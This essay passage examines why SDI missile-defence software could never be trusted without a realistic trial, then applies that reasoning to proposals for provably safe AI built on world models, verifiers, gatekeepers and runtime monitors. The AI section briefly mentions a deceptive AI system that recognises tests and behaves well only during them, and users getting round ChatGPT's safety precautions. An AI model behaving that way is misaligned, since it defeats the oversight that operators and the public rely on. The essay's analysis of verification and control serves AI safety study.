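A proof would have been very valuable for such a system because it can be checked without a war. In his essay on program verification, Parnas observed that proofs had been completed for programs of up to about 500 lines, which agrees with Smith's estimate of several hundred. Parnas also thought that a proof would mean little without a specification, which SDI still lacked. Smith went further and asked what a proof would be worth if a specification did exist.

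Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, defended SDI, telling a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software. He disagreed with Parnas about what engineers could achieve without proofs, but he was no more hopeful about proofs themselves. In an article that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, he wrote that even perfect verification leaves the hardest part of the task undone, arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

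Parnas also rejected artificial intelligence and automatic programming as solutions. He distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". One is any use of computers for problems that previously required human intelligence, which describes a goal but offers no general method for reaching it. The other is programs built from rules of thumb, often taken from human experts. Programmers develop these rules by trial and error, and Parnas found the results less predictable than ordinary software, a particular drawback when realistic trials are impossible. He regarded automatic programming, in which a computer writes a program from a description, as a grand name for programming in a higher-level language, since somebody still has to decide exactly what the program should do.

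In two other essays, Parnas argued that software engineering research would not bring large enough improvements, and that military funding was an inefficient way to support it. He was replying to people who wanted to fund SDI for the sake of the research even if the defence proved impossible. The programme's early spending partly supports his scepticism. By June 1987, the SDIO had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management. By the Office's count, this included $78 million for simulations and the technology to run them, but only $4.6 million for software verification and $2.5 million for new software engineering techniques.

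### Errors, failure and belief

People who argued about SDI's software often conflated the claims that it would contain errors, that it would fail, and that nobody could have good grounds for believing it would work.

Both sides, including the Eastport Study Group, accepted that the software would contain errors. We can infer little from this about whether the system would work, because many errors do no more harm than a misspelled word on a screen. In a 1987 letter, Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions". A low error rate does not make a system effective, since a single remaining error might disable it.

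Parnas sometimes sounded as if he were making the much stronger claim that the software would fail. But he could not have been certain of that. Software based on doubtful assumptions might still happen to work, and ruling that out would require the knowledge of the future battle that Parnas said nobody had.

In his essay on trust, however, Parnas concluded that because the demands were extreme and nobody could test the system, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He made the same point the following year in the title of a two-page conference paper, *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986).

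This claim is enough for his conclusion because Reagan had asked for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. A defence can do that only if leaders are prepared to rely on it instead of the threat of retaliation, and they have to decide this before a war. They would need good grounds for confidence, which could come from use, realistic trials or closely similar systems. SDI's software did not have enough of any of these. The argument holds even if the software were perfect, because leaders who had no way of knowing that would still need the threat of retaliation.

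Brooks asked how good the system would have to be. Adams illustrates the question with a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of 10,000 missiles and lets ten through. Parnas replied in a letter that "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is", and that above all we have to know it will not fail catastrophically. Leaders cannot rely on the 99.9 per cent figure unless somebody has grounds for it.

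Supporters of SDI often cited earlier inventions that experts had called impossible. In a *Technology Review* article that Adams summarises, Herbert Lin answered that experts' past mistakes did not make this system possible. The examples are even less useful against Parnas's claim that nobody could be confident the system would work. Inventors usually proved doubters wrong by showing them a working machine, but only a nuclear war could show that SDI worked.

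The argument is weaker against a defence with more modest aims. According to Adams, Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport Study Group, thought any progress towards a complete defence would be a major accomplishment. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet Union could not be certain the system would fail, and so might be more reluctant to attack, even though the United States could not be certain it would work. The Office also thought the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable in a first phase that had only a small effect on the strategic balance.

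### The verdict of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress specifically asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether SDI's software requirements were feasible, and the Office devoted a chapter of its 1988 study to the question. Its findings largely agree with Parnas, but they are not a fully independent check on him, because he served on the study's advisory panel and supplied the definition of trustworthiness that the Office used. The panel also included defence company executives, the SDIO's chief scientist was an invited observer, and the Office took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

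The chapter distinguishes correctness from trustworthiness. Software is correct if it satisfies its specification, and trustworthy if people can be confident that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. A program that misspells a word on a screen is incorrect but may deserve complete trust. A warning program can be correct but untrustworthy if its specification omits the moon and it reports a moonrise as an attack.

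Parnas suggested that testers might express trustworthiness as a number, such as a chance below 1 in 1,000 that an unacceptable flaw remains after testing. To estimate that chance, they would run the program on a random selection of its possible inputs and internal states. They would need to know the full range of both and be able to recognise a catastrophic result. For a missile defence, this would mean understanding the enemy's weapons and countermeasures and closely reproducing the conditions of a nuclear war.

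The Office defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 per cent or less of what was expected. A system meant to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The Office admitted that the figure was arbitrary. The figure is also lenient, since a defence that stopped 2,000 of the 10,000 would not count as a catastrophic failure even though 8,000 warheads would get through.

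Because nobody could measure how dependable the software would be, the Office looked at what dependable systems had in common. It compared SDI with SAFEGUARD and AT&T's telephone network, the two systems people most often mentioned as comparable.

| Characteristic | SDI | SAFEGUARD | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long service, including rough treatment | No | No | Yes |
| Surroundings that designers can predict | No | No | Yes |
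| Failures that cost users little | No | No | Yes |
| Requirements that seldom change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier systems that engineers understand well | No | Yes | Yes |
| A design that is simple | Unknown | Uncertain | Yes |
| A carefully controlled development process | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

SDI lacked five of the seven characteristics, and it was too early to judge the other two because the system had no design yet. Nobody knows how much each characteristic contributes, so we can't turn the comparison into a probability. But it does show that there was little of the usual evidence for trusting SDI.

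Findings 7 and 8 are the study's main conclusions about software. In Finding 7, the Office judged that there might always be unanswerable questions about how dependable the software was and how much confidence anyone could place in estimates of its dependability. It saw a probability "large enough to take seriously" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It also thought the software might never pass the more realistic peacetime tests, because fixing the problems from one test could cause new ones in the next. It did not expect software engineering to improve enough in the foreseeable future to change this situation much.

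In Finding 8, the Office concluded that there was no adequate model for developing, producing, testing and maintaining software for a full-scale missile defence. The telephone network, SAFEGUARD, air traffic control and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence system all differed significantly from such a defence. Adding a midcourse defence would probably make the software more complex than that of any existing system.

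Finding 7 combines two of the claims about SDI's software. The first, that its dependability would be in doubt, is Parnas's claim about belief, and it follows from the lack of a realistic trial. The second, that it would have a significant probability of failure, is a prediction based on experience with other large systems. The second claim is less secure because the Office put no number on the probability and said that any estimate would be subjective, but Parnas's conclusion does not depend on it.

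SDIO officials disagreed, and the Office recorded their view in Finding 7. They maintained that the software problems would be manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They also pointed out that the United States had deployed earlier military systems, such as AEGIS and the Minuteman nuclear missile, without testing them completely. They considered SDI's problem no more serious than that of any other advanced military system.

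These examples show that governments will deploy weapons without a full trial, but not that they have good reason to trust them. AEGIS had operated only under simulated and test conditions, and the Office thought that its success was "not yet fully determined". Minuteman is the better example, because the Office acknowledged that both superpowers relied on nuclear missiles that nobody had tested in operation. But a retaliatory missile can deter an enemy who merely suspects that it will work. A country's own leaders would have to be confident that a defence would work before they gave up retaliation in favour of it.

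## The defenders' argument: design the system so that its software can be tested

The Eastport Study Group agreed with Parnas that nobody could test a missile defence at full scale short of a war. It argued that the same was true of the American nuclear force, which it was confident would work. SDIO officials made a similar point about the Minuteman missile. The Eastport group gave two reasons for its confidence.

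Missiles act independently, so one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion of hits in a war. Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles also differ from one another, so if the Soviet Union found a way to counter one of them, the others would still be a credible threat.

A missile defence would not need more hardware than any one of these three forces, but the group thought that "excessive reliance on coordination" between its parts could make it harder to test. The battle-management software handles this coordination, and designers can choose how much coordination to require. The group therefore proposed making the parts so independent that testing a few would show how the whole defence would perform.

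### Fitting the weapons to the software

The armed forces had usually acquired weapons first and added the means of controlling them later. The Fletcher study had already warned against this "applique approach", but the Eastport group found that SDI's contractors were following it anyway. Ten contractor studies of possible designs had begun early in 1985, and those that the group reviewed started from the sensors and weapons. They put battle management at less than five per cent of the total cost and assumed that programmers could quickly add it at the end.

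The contractors had also copied an example from the Fletcher study too literally. In it, every sensor and weapon gets all the information that might be relevant to it from a shared file of every tracked object. The Fletcher team had offered this as an ideal for estimating how much computing a defence would need. They had also asked how well a system could assign weapons using only local data, but the contractors had not pursued that question.

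The group judged that these designs had enough sensors and weapons but were not feasible, because they required overly sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. So the SDIO's own panel rejected the designs for reasons close to those of Parnas, but unlike him, it believed that other designs would avoid the problem.

The group did not expect new programming methods to help much. It thought the limits on the complexity and reliability of software were "relatively inflexible", and it told the SDIO not to count on program verification, artificial intelligence or automatic programming to be sufficient in themselves. The designers would have to accept less efficient use of the weapons in return for simpler software. The group expected pressure to do the opposite, because weapons and sensors would account for nearly all the cost, and a clever program that saved a few shots would always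 seem worth the money. Engineers could estimate the saving in dollars, but programmers had no way to do that for the added risk of failure. The group wanted the SDIO to choose the simplest software as a matter of policy, without waiting for proof that it was necessary.

### Battle groups

In September 1985 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* wrote that a missile defence would have to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to within milliseconds. The Eastport group disagreed, and compared the defence to an army, whose commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. It proposed organising the satellites into battle groups whose membership would change as they orbited. Each group would track and attack the missiles within its reach and send a summary to the next level of command.

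This works because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals. A weapon doesn't immediately need details about missiles far beyond its range, so coordination over larger distances can take more time. Satellites a few hundred kilometres apart might share their measurements every 10 milliseconds to locate a missile. The central command would need only a summary, updated about once a second.

A defence also does not need the kind of consistency that makes large computer networks difficult to build. If a bank loses a single transaction, its records are wrong from then on. If radiation from a nuclear explosion erases a satellite's data, the satellite can build a new picture from fresh sensor readings while the others keep working.

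Because the satellites act independently, two of them may shoot at the same missile. The group estimated how many shots this would waste with a preliminary analysis and simulations of the boost phase, in which each weapon platform chose its targets using only local sensor data. The platforms needed about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence to destroy the same number of missiles.

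Some coordination would remain. Locating a missile by comparing several sensors' views requires close local cooperation, and the authority to fire has to come from the centre. In midcourse, the software would also have to predict each warhead's path and choose targets so that no area faced too many warheads at once in the terminal phase. The group thought this would substantially reduce the number of warheads getting through, but admitted that it would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation. Testing battle groups separately would therefore leave out one of the forms of coordination that the group valued most.

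### From one battle group to the whole defence

The group's central inference was that if each battle group works when tested separately, the whole system will work too. This follows only if the battle groups do not interfere with one another and do not share a cause of failure.

The group itself described how the first condition can fail. An operating system, the software that runs a computer's other programs, may work perfectly under a light load but fail under a heavy one, because the heavy load creates combinations of delays and faults its designers did not anticipate. A test of one battle group would therefore have to load it as heavily as a war would. If a neighbouring group failed, the load would rise further, because the missiles the neighbour missed would still be coming.

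The group's own example of a missile that succeeds in 16 of 20 tests shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the missile's true success rate is 80 per cent and an army launches 1,000 of them. If they fail independently, the number that succeed will almost certainly be between 760 and 840. But if they all contain a fault that appears only in wartime conditions, none may succeed, even though the peacetime tests would have looked the same.

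The layers of a missile defence raise the same difficulty. Suppose that each of three layers misses 20 per cent of the warheads that an attacker sends against it in a test. The number that get past all three depends on whether the layers miss the same warheads:

```
Independent misses:   0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008   (80 of 10,000 get through)
A fully shared cause: 0.2 × 1   × 1   = 0.2     (2,000 of 10,000 get through)
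```

In the second case, whatever hides a warhead from the first layer also hides it from the other two, so they add nothing. Most real cases would lie in between. If 5 per cent of the warheads look like decoys to every layer, and each layer independently misses about 15.8 per cent of the rest, then each layer still misses 20 per cent in total. But about 5.4 per cent of the warheads now get through all three layers, nearly seven times as many as in the independent case.

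Testing each layer separately would give 20 per cent every time. Testers could tell the cases apart only by sending the same warheads against all three layers, including the kind that fools all three. The separate tests therefore don't support the additional assumption that the layers are independent, and the attacker has a strong reason to look for a way to make it false.

Decentralisation protects well against some failures. If an explosion destroys one satellite, or an unusual local situation triggers an error in its program, the others can continue. It protects much less well if every satellite runs the same program and the enemy launches a new kind of decoy, because they will all encounter it and make the same mistake.

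### Different programs and common mistakes

The group proposed that different companies build different parts of the defence, each with its own hardware and software, so that an error in one company's program would be unlikely to appear in another's. The parts would communicate according to shared rules.

The same idea, applied within a single computer, leads to "N-version programming". Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and a decision procedure selects an answer from their outputs. If two versions each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a million cases. The Eastport group called for larger experiments and for research into whether programmers' errors were highly correlated. A high correlation would be an argument against the method.

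Teams that work separately might still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. If they did, engineers could not simply multiply the versions' failure rates to find the chance that all of them would fail together. A second version could still catch some of the errors in the first, but all the versions would share any mistake in the specification, such as leaving out the moon, as happened at Thule.

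The group conceded that the software would contain errors, and wanted designers to reduce their number and then make the system tolerate the rest. It noted that errors in the space shuttle's software had delayed launches, but that none had yet appeared in flight in the critical code for ascent and descent.

Several of its suggestions would limit the damage from an error. A program could check whether a calculated quantity was physically possible, or refuse to add metres to grams. It could also report how far its sensors disagreed. A count of 600 launches, give or take 400, would cast doubt on the warning, while 600 give or take 4 would be a much better basis for activating the defence. But the narrow margin is reassuring only if the sensors reached their estimates independently, because sensors that all mistook the same thing for a missile would also agree closely. Mathematical proof might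 also add confidence in a few small, critical programs, such as those that control the release of weapons.

### Simulated attacks on real satellites

The group gave simulation a larger role than Parnas or Smith did. It thought simulation done with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse" could largely replace traditional testing. It proposed simulators at three levels of detail. The most detailed would model individual sensors and weapons and might run far slower than real time. The middle level would run in real time and connect to actual equipment. The least detailed would run much faster than real time, so that planners could compare strategies over many battles.

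The middle level would allow what the group called in-line testing. Engineers would send simulated data to a satellite already in orbit, let its actual computers and programs respond, and simulate the effects of its weapons. They could do this before deployment and throughout the system's service. They could also introduce faults and remove components to see whether the software recovered, as NASA did with its "trouble-simulators". Separate "red teams" would invent attacks.

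This is the strongest part of the defenders' case, because it would give the software something like the long period of service that Parnas thought it could never have. Programmers would find and correct errors in the deployed system over many years. The tests would exercise the real computers, communication links and battle-management programs under loads as heavy as the simulator could supply. But the simulator would also supply the sensor data, so the tests would not show what the sensors would detect in a nuclear war. The programs could become very reliable against the simulated enemy without anyone knowing how closely it resembled the real one.

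The group tried to reduce this uncertainty by asking for several simulators, built by different organisations and checked by independent reviewers. It opposed giving the work to a single government test centre, partly because secrecy there would reduce outside scrutiny and confidence in the results. But it also wanted the simulators to use the same abstractions and models, so that similar inputs would give similar results. Comparing such simulators would be a good way to find programming errors but a poor way to find a false assumption about Soviet decoys, because every simulator would contain the same assumption.

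Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president at AT&T Bell Laboratories, also thought the aim should be a system that could withstand errors. Adams reports that he told the Senate the question was whether the whole system could be robust despite its faults, and that he believed the public telephone network had demonstrated most of the necessary features. Charles Zraket, who headed the MITRE Corporation, a military systems research organisation, was more cautious. He wanted testers to run the actual code from end to end, since a simulated version might behave differently, and he thought nobody could judge reliability conclusively without much more research on a specific design.

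The Eastport group was confident that feasible designs existed, but it had not built one. It recommended several competing prototypes, each beginning with about 25 person-years of work, and urged the SDIO to let contractors start again when an approach failed. It acknowledged that experts can predict the success of a software design fairly accurately only if they have built something similar, and that a system much larger than its prototype may run into entirely new problems. Its conclusion that the software was feasible was therefore an expert forecast, like Parnas's opposite conclusion. The group also wrote that the effectiveness of the defence would never be more than hypothetical if nobody could test the system convincingly.

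### McCarthy's reply to the critics

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was more optimistic about proof than the Eastport group. In *Computing for SDI*, a working draft from July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that "no law of computer science" prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He thought the work might take great effort and a long time, but programmers could develop the necessary techniques while other engineers developed the weapons.

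McCarthy proposed combining proof with simulation. Programmers would need a simulated environment for ordinary debugging, and he suggested making it more demanding than they expected the real world to be. For mathematical verification, they would also need to write the environment as a program that interacted with the defence software, so that the proof could cover both programs together. McCarthy recognised that the models of the enemy's weapons would be uncertain. He concluded that the software must adapt to these uncertainties, which made mathematical methods especially important.

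This is an improvement on a proof that assumes one fixed attack, because the simulated environment could allow the enemy a wide range of choices and the proof could cover all of them. The proof would not cover any choice left out of the environment, so Smith's objection would still apply there.

McCarthy's main example was an electronic switching program at AT&T. He wrote that it was about as long as the program expected for SDI, had a more complex structure, and had worked when AT&T turned it on even though nobody had tested it from end to end. His figures were rough. The July draft implies about ten million instructions, while McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), drafted in August, gives close to 50 million lines. The letter to Congress from AT&T's own designers about new equipment also gives a less hopeful picture. The example is evidence that a huge program can work without a complete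 test, but it gives little reason to expect that a particular one will.

The August draft responded partly to Anthony Ralston, a computer scientist who had told the journal *Science* that SDI's software problems "doom it to failure". McCarthy was right that no theorem in computer science ruled out ten million correct lines of code, and that Ralston could not have known the defence would fail. But the lack of such a theorem does not provide the grounds for confidence that Parnas was asking for.

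In a further *Statement on SDI*, drafted in December 1985, McCarthy accepted that the critics had identified real difficulties but said that they "jump to the conclusion" that nobody could overcome them. He thought nobody could fully judge the software until someone proposed a definite system. He also suggested a survey of how many failures, delays and cost overruns software had caused in earlier projects. Without one, he relied on his impression from newspapers that hardware failed far more often than software in the space programme. He inferred that software had not yet used its share of money and time, so SDI could afford to spend much more on it.

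The comparison with hardware is weaker than it looks, because programmers for the space programme could correct their software between flights. Its low failure rate partly reflects the kind of experience that SDI would lack. If the missing design made it too early to say that SDI's software would fail, as McCarthy argued, it was also too early to be confident that it would succeed. He maintained his position in McCarthy (1987), a letter to the *Stanford Daily* that rejected a claim attributed to Terry Winograd that people who understood computers agreed SDI's computers could not work.

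### Thousands of independent interceptors

By 1989 the SDIO was considering Brilliant Pebbles, a design that took decentralisation much further. It would have put thousands of small, relatively cheap satellites into low orbit. Each would have carried its own sensors and a powerful computer, so that it could find a missile and destroy it by collision with little central guidance.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, used this design to answer the Office of Technology Assessment's warning of a catastrophic failure. Its *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) argued that critics had imagined one enormous program in a central computer. The foundation argued that many small programs would be easier to write and test, and that the failure of one would not bring down the rest. New weapons could be added one at a time. Human commanders would decide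 when to begin a battle, and separate laser and radio links would make communications harder to jam. The foundation also corrected press reports that the Office had predicted SDI's failure. The Office had said only that the probability of a catastrophic failure was significant.

Brilliant Pebbles would remove much of the coordination that had worried the Eastport group. The difficulties that Parnas traced to the enemy's control over the attack, the lack of a realistic trial and the shortness of the war would remain, because his argument did not depend on a central computer. If thousands of interceptors ran copies of one program, they would also share its mistakes. Adams notes that the Office of Technology Assessment thought the proposed designs were not specific enough to support the advantages claimed for them.

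The foundation agreed with Parnas that leaders would need a demonstration of reliability before a war. It proposed exhaustive simulated attacks, and reasoned that these would be realistic because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. But to make the simulations realistic, the designers would still have to know what data a war would produce.

### How good the defence had to be

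The defenders also disputed the standard Parnas applied. The Eastport group expected the deployments of the 1990s to fall short of "near-perfect" but to intercept enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure of the result. Even successful Soviet countermeasures, such as decoys and faster-burning rockets, would reduce the useful load a missile could carry. The group thought that by 2000 to 2010 a defence might be good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably assured of success. The United States would then no longer have to depend solely on the threat of retaliation. McCarthy likewise wrote that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

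Parnas's evidence leaves it uncertain whether the software would work, which makes the defence useless as a replacement for retaliation, but under the lower standard it could still be somewhat useful as an addition. Suppose a defence would stop half of all warheads if its software worked and none if it failed, and that the chance of failure can only be narrowed to between 20 and 80 per cent. An American president could not give up retaliation on that basis, since the software might well fail and half the warheads would get through even if it worked. But a Soviet planner who needed nearly all the warheads to arrive would face at least a 20 per cent chance that the attack would not achieve its purpose.

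Most of Parnas's premises still hold after this change, but his conclusion depends on the higher standard. In the abstract of his 1986 conference paper, Parnas described eliminating the fear of nuclear weapons as Reagan's "laudable goal" and argued that an untrustworthy system "will not allow us to abandon deterrence". A defender who never meant to abandon deterrence can accept that claim and still want the system.

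The modest defence works by creating doubt, but the Soviet Union might have less doubt than the United States if it discovered a weakness or prepared a countermeasure in secret. Congress would also need some estimate of how well the defence would work to decide whether the added doubt was worth the cost. Parnas's answer to Brooks, that people have to know with high confidence how good the system is, therefore keeps some force, although a rough estimate might be enough for this decision. The Soviet response could also cancel whatever the defence had gained. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas warned that SDI would stimulate "counter-developments and more nuclear weapons".

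The higher standard came from the way SDI was described to Parnas when the Defense Department invited him to join its panel. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite*, a German article on why he would not work on the programme, Parnas (1987) recalled hearing that SDI would offer a way out of the arms race and end the fear of nuclear weapons by destroying them in flight. In the interview he said that he had repeatedly met scientists who knew that the SDI Reagan described "isn't real" but defended it because it was good for their laboratories or companies. Old friends had written to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. This charge concerns their motives and does not count against the engineering of a decentralised defence, but it explains why he would not let SDI's supporters replace the president's goal with an easier one while the public was still paying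 for the first.

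## The case for proving AI systems safe relative to a world model

In 1985 McCarthy suggested that programmers write the enemy's possible behaviour as a program, then prove something about that program and the defence software together. Some researchers now want to do much the same for AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that people can control machines more intelligent than themselves only if every risky action requires a proof that it meets human requirements. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this family of ideas a name and a common definition. The paper's seventeen signatories include Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a proof or numerical bound showing that it meets a safety specification relative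 to a world model.

### Why they want proofs

A proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a proof checker of only 300 lines. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro concluded that people could let an AI system search for the proof even if they didn't understand the system or suspected it was hostile, because they would have to trust only the small program that checks the proof.

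The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this requirement to physical devices, using secure hardware that checks a proof before the device acts. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design program, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each not operate without a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

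"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the claim in its title on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. The paper argues that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI system may find that way. But the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, and they may simply be too weak to exclude something that never happens. Axioms that are wrong about the world are more dangerous than weak ones, because they can yield a valid proof of safety for a system that does harm.

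Dalrymple and colleagues relied more on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also carry over only to similar conditions, and powerful AI systems will themselves change the conditions in which they work. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only there. The paper's model for doing better is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. (Engineers presumably also learned from the collapses, which is closer to how Parnas thought software improves.)

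Parnas held that software becomes trustworthy only through use. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that even extensive use is enough to make an advanced AI system trustworthy, although they would still use testing alongside proof.

### The three parts and their levels

Besides the world model, the framework has a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier determines whether the system meets the specification in the model and produces a certificate that other people can check.

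Without a world model, a verifier could only check a system's outputs, for example that it never prints certain words. But harm usually depends on the effects of those outputs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) makes this point about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A guardrail meant to protect a user's bank balance has to predict how a purchase will affect the balance, which it can't determine from the wording of the agent's message.

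A typical guarantee has this form:

```
Pr( harm within T steps | world model M, policy π )  ≤  ε
```

The policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. T is the number of steps the guarantee covers, and ε is the risk people have agreed to accept. If ε is zero, the verifier has to prove that harm never occurs in the model. Because the formula includes M, the guarantee is a probabilistic version of what Smith called relative consistency.

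Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test against their own | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A standard set of tests |
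| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts audit in full | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
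| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | A Level 6 search that looks first where failure is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

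The paper calls for a verifier at Level 8 or above. The three ratings are independent, so a Level 9 verifier can be paired with a Level 1 world model, which would produce a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody had examined. A high verifier rating is therefore not evidence that the model fits the world.

Engineers can write world models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, and have done this for aircraft controllers, according to the paper. It predicts that machines will have to learn models of people, economies and ecosystems from data. One system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Level 5 suits only properties that do not depend on the surroundings, like the correctness of the factoring program. Even a Level 4 model would not be enough by itself to show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends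 on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Specifications involve a similar trade-off between reach and rigour. Rules for avoiding collisions or staying within a safe region are routine in robot and drone design, but "harm" in general is much harder to specify. The paper suggests that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some normal standard and an alternative event would have led to a better one. It calls this definition only a starting point. Designers can replace harm with something easier to measure, but a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy the substitute may find one that people would still count as harmful.

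Simple rules are still useful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts neural-network guardrails, which only make violations less likely, with fixed rules in code, which can exclude a particular violation altogether. It is not yet clear whether the existing rules cover what practical deployments need.

### One action through the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a program that blocks any action by an AI system unless the verifier approves it. Suppose an AI system manages the electric-car chargers on a street. One cable, which can carry 100 kilowatts, supplies the whole street. The households are using 60 kilowatts, and each charger adds 7. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the load will exceed 100 kilowatts at any point in the next 45 minutes.

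The world model says that household demand rises by at most 5 kilowatts in a quarter-hour, except for rare jumps, which have a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 in each quarter-hour. It gives no probabilities for the smaller rises, so the verifier has to assume the worst of them. The AI system first proposes to switch on four chargers and then, when the gatekeeper blocks this, three:

```
Four chargers:    60 + 28 + (3 × 5) = 103 kW    over the limit: blocked

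Three chargers:   60 + 21 + (3 × 5) =  96 kW    safe unless demand jumps
                  chance of a jump  ≤  3 × 0.00001  =  0.00003
                  accepted risk                     =  0.0001     approved
```

The gatekeeper can do this arithmetic itself. For a complicated plan, the AI system would have to submit a proof, and the gatekeeper would only check it. The gatekeeper would block any action without a valid proof.

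Four chargers would probably have been fine, since demand seldom rises by the maximum three times in a row. A cautious gatekeeper blocks some harmless actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm that judges arbitrary programs can block all the dangerous ones without also blocking some harmless ones. The result does not rule out a gatekeeper that errs on the side of safety, and it doesn't apply to the chargers, because a three-step calculation in a simple model always finishes.

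After approval, Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to check the running system for signs that the world model is wrong. If demand in the street rose by 9 kilowatts in the first quarter-hour, the monitor would report a departure from the model and a simple backup program would switch off the chargers, bringing the load down to 69 kilowatts. Switching off is safe here, but a self-driving car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop. The approval expires after three quarter-hours, and the AI system then needs a new one. A short horizon makes the proof easier and limits how far events can drift from the model before somebody checks.

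Suppose the cable has corroded and can carry only 75 kilowatts. The proof is still valid and the monitor detects normal demand, but three chargers running at once overload the cable. The designers would have caught this only if they had thought of corrosion and put a sensor on the cable.

### How proponents allow for a wrong model

The model of household demand gives a range instead of a prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this wherever the surroundings are too complicated to predict, especially for human behaviour. The model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case. This deliberate over-approximation can make the gatekeeper block harmless actions, but it won't make a dangerous one look safe as long as the list includes what actually happens.

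In their formal definition, a world model returns a whole set of probability distributions for each state and action. The guarantee must then hold for every member of the set:

```
for every model m in the set:   Pr( harm within T steps | m, π )  ≤  ε
```

This handles what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people have no good basis for assigning probabilities. When they do have one, they can give each candidate model a weight and use Bayes' rule to revise the weights as evidence arrives. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to derive a cautious bound from such weights. The paper compares the candidate models, which it calls theories, to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee acts only when its most worried member thinks the risk is acceptable, the member who is right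 must think so too.

Taking every worry equally seriously would stop nearly all action, so the method ignores theories that the evidence has made very implausible. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps one only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories above it. Suppose that three theories remain and the gatekeeper blocks anything with a chance of harm above 5 per cent:

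| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 3.6 per cent, so a gatekeeper that relied on averages would approve the action. If α is 0.1, theory C drops out, the highest remaining prediction is 2 per cent and the gatekeeper also approves. If α is 0.04, theory C stays in and the gatekeeper blocks the action. The choice of α therefore matters a great deal, and the paper's main theorem says how small it has to be:

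```
If     α  <  δ × (weight of the true theory before any evidence)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step:
       true chance of harm  ≤  highest chance predicted by any theory kept
```

The theorem holds even if the world changes or observations depend on one another, but the true theory must be on the list from the start, with a weight above zero. If every theory on the list had left out the moon, the officers at Thule would have got no warning from the theorem.

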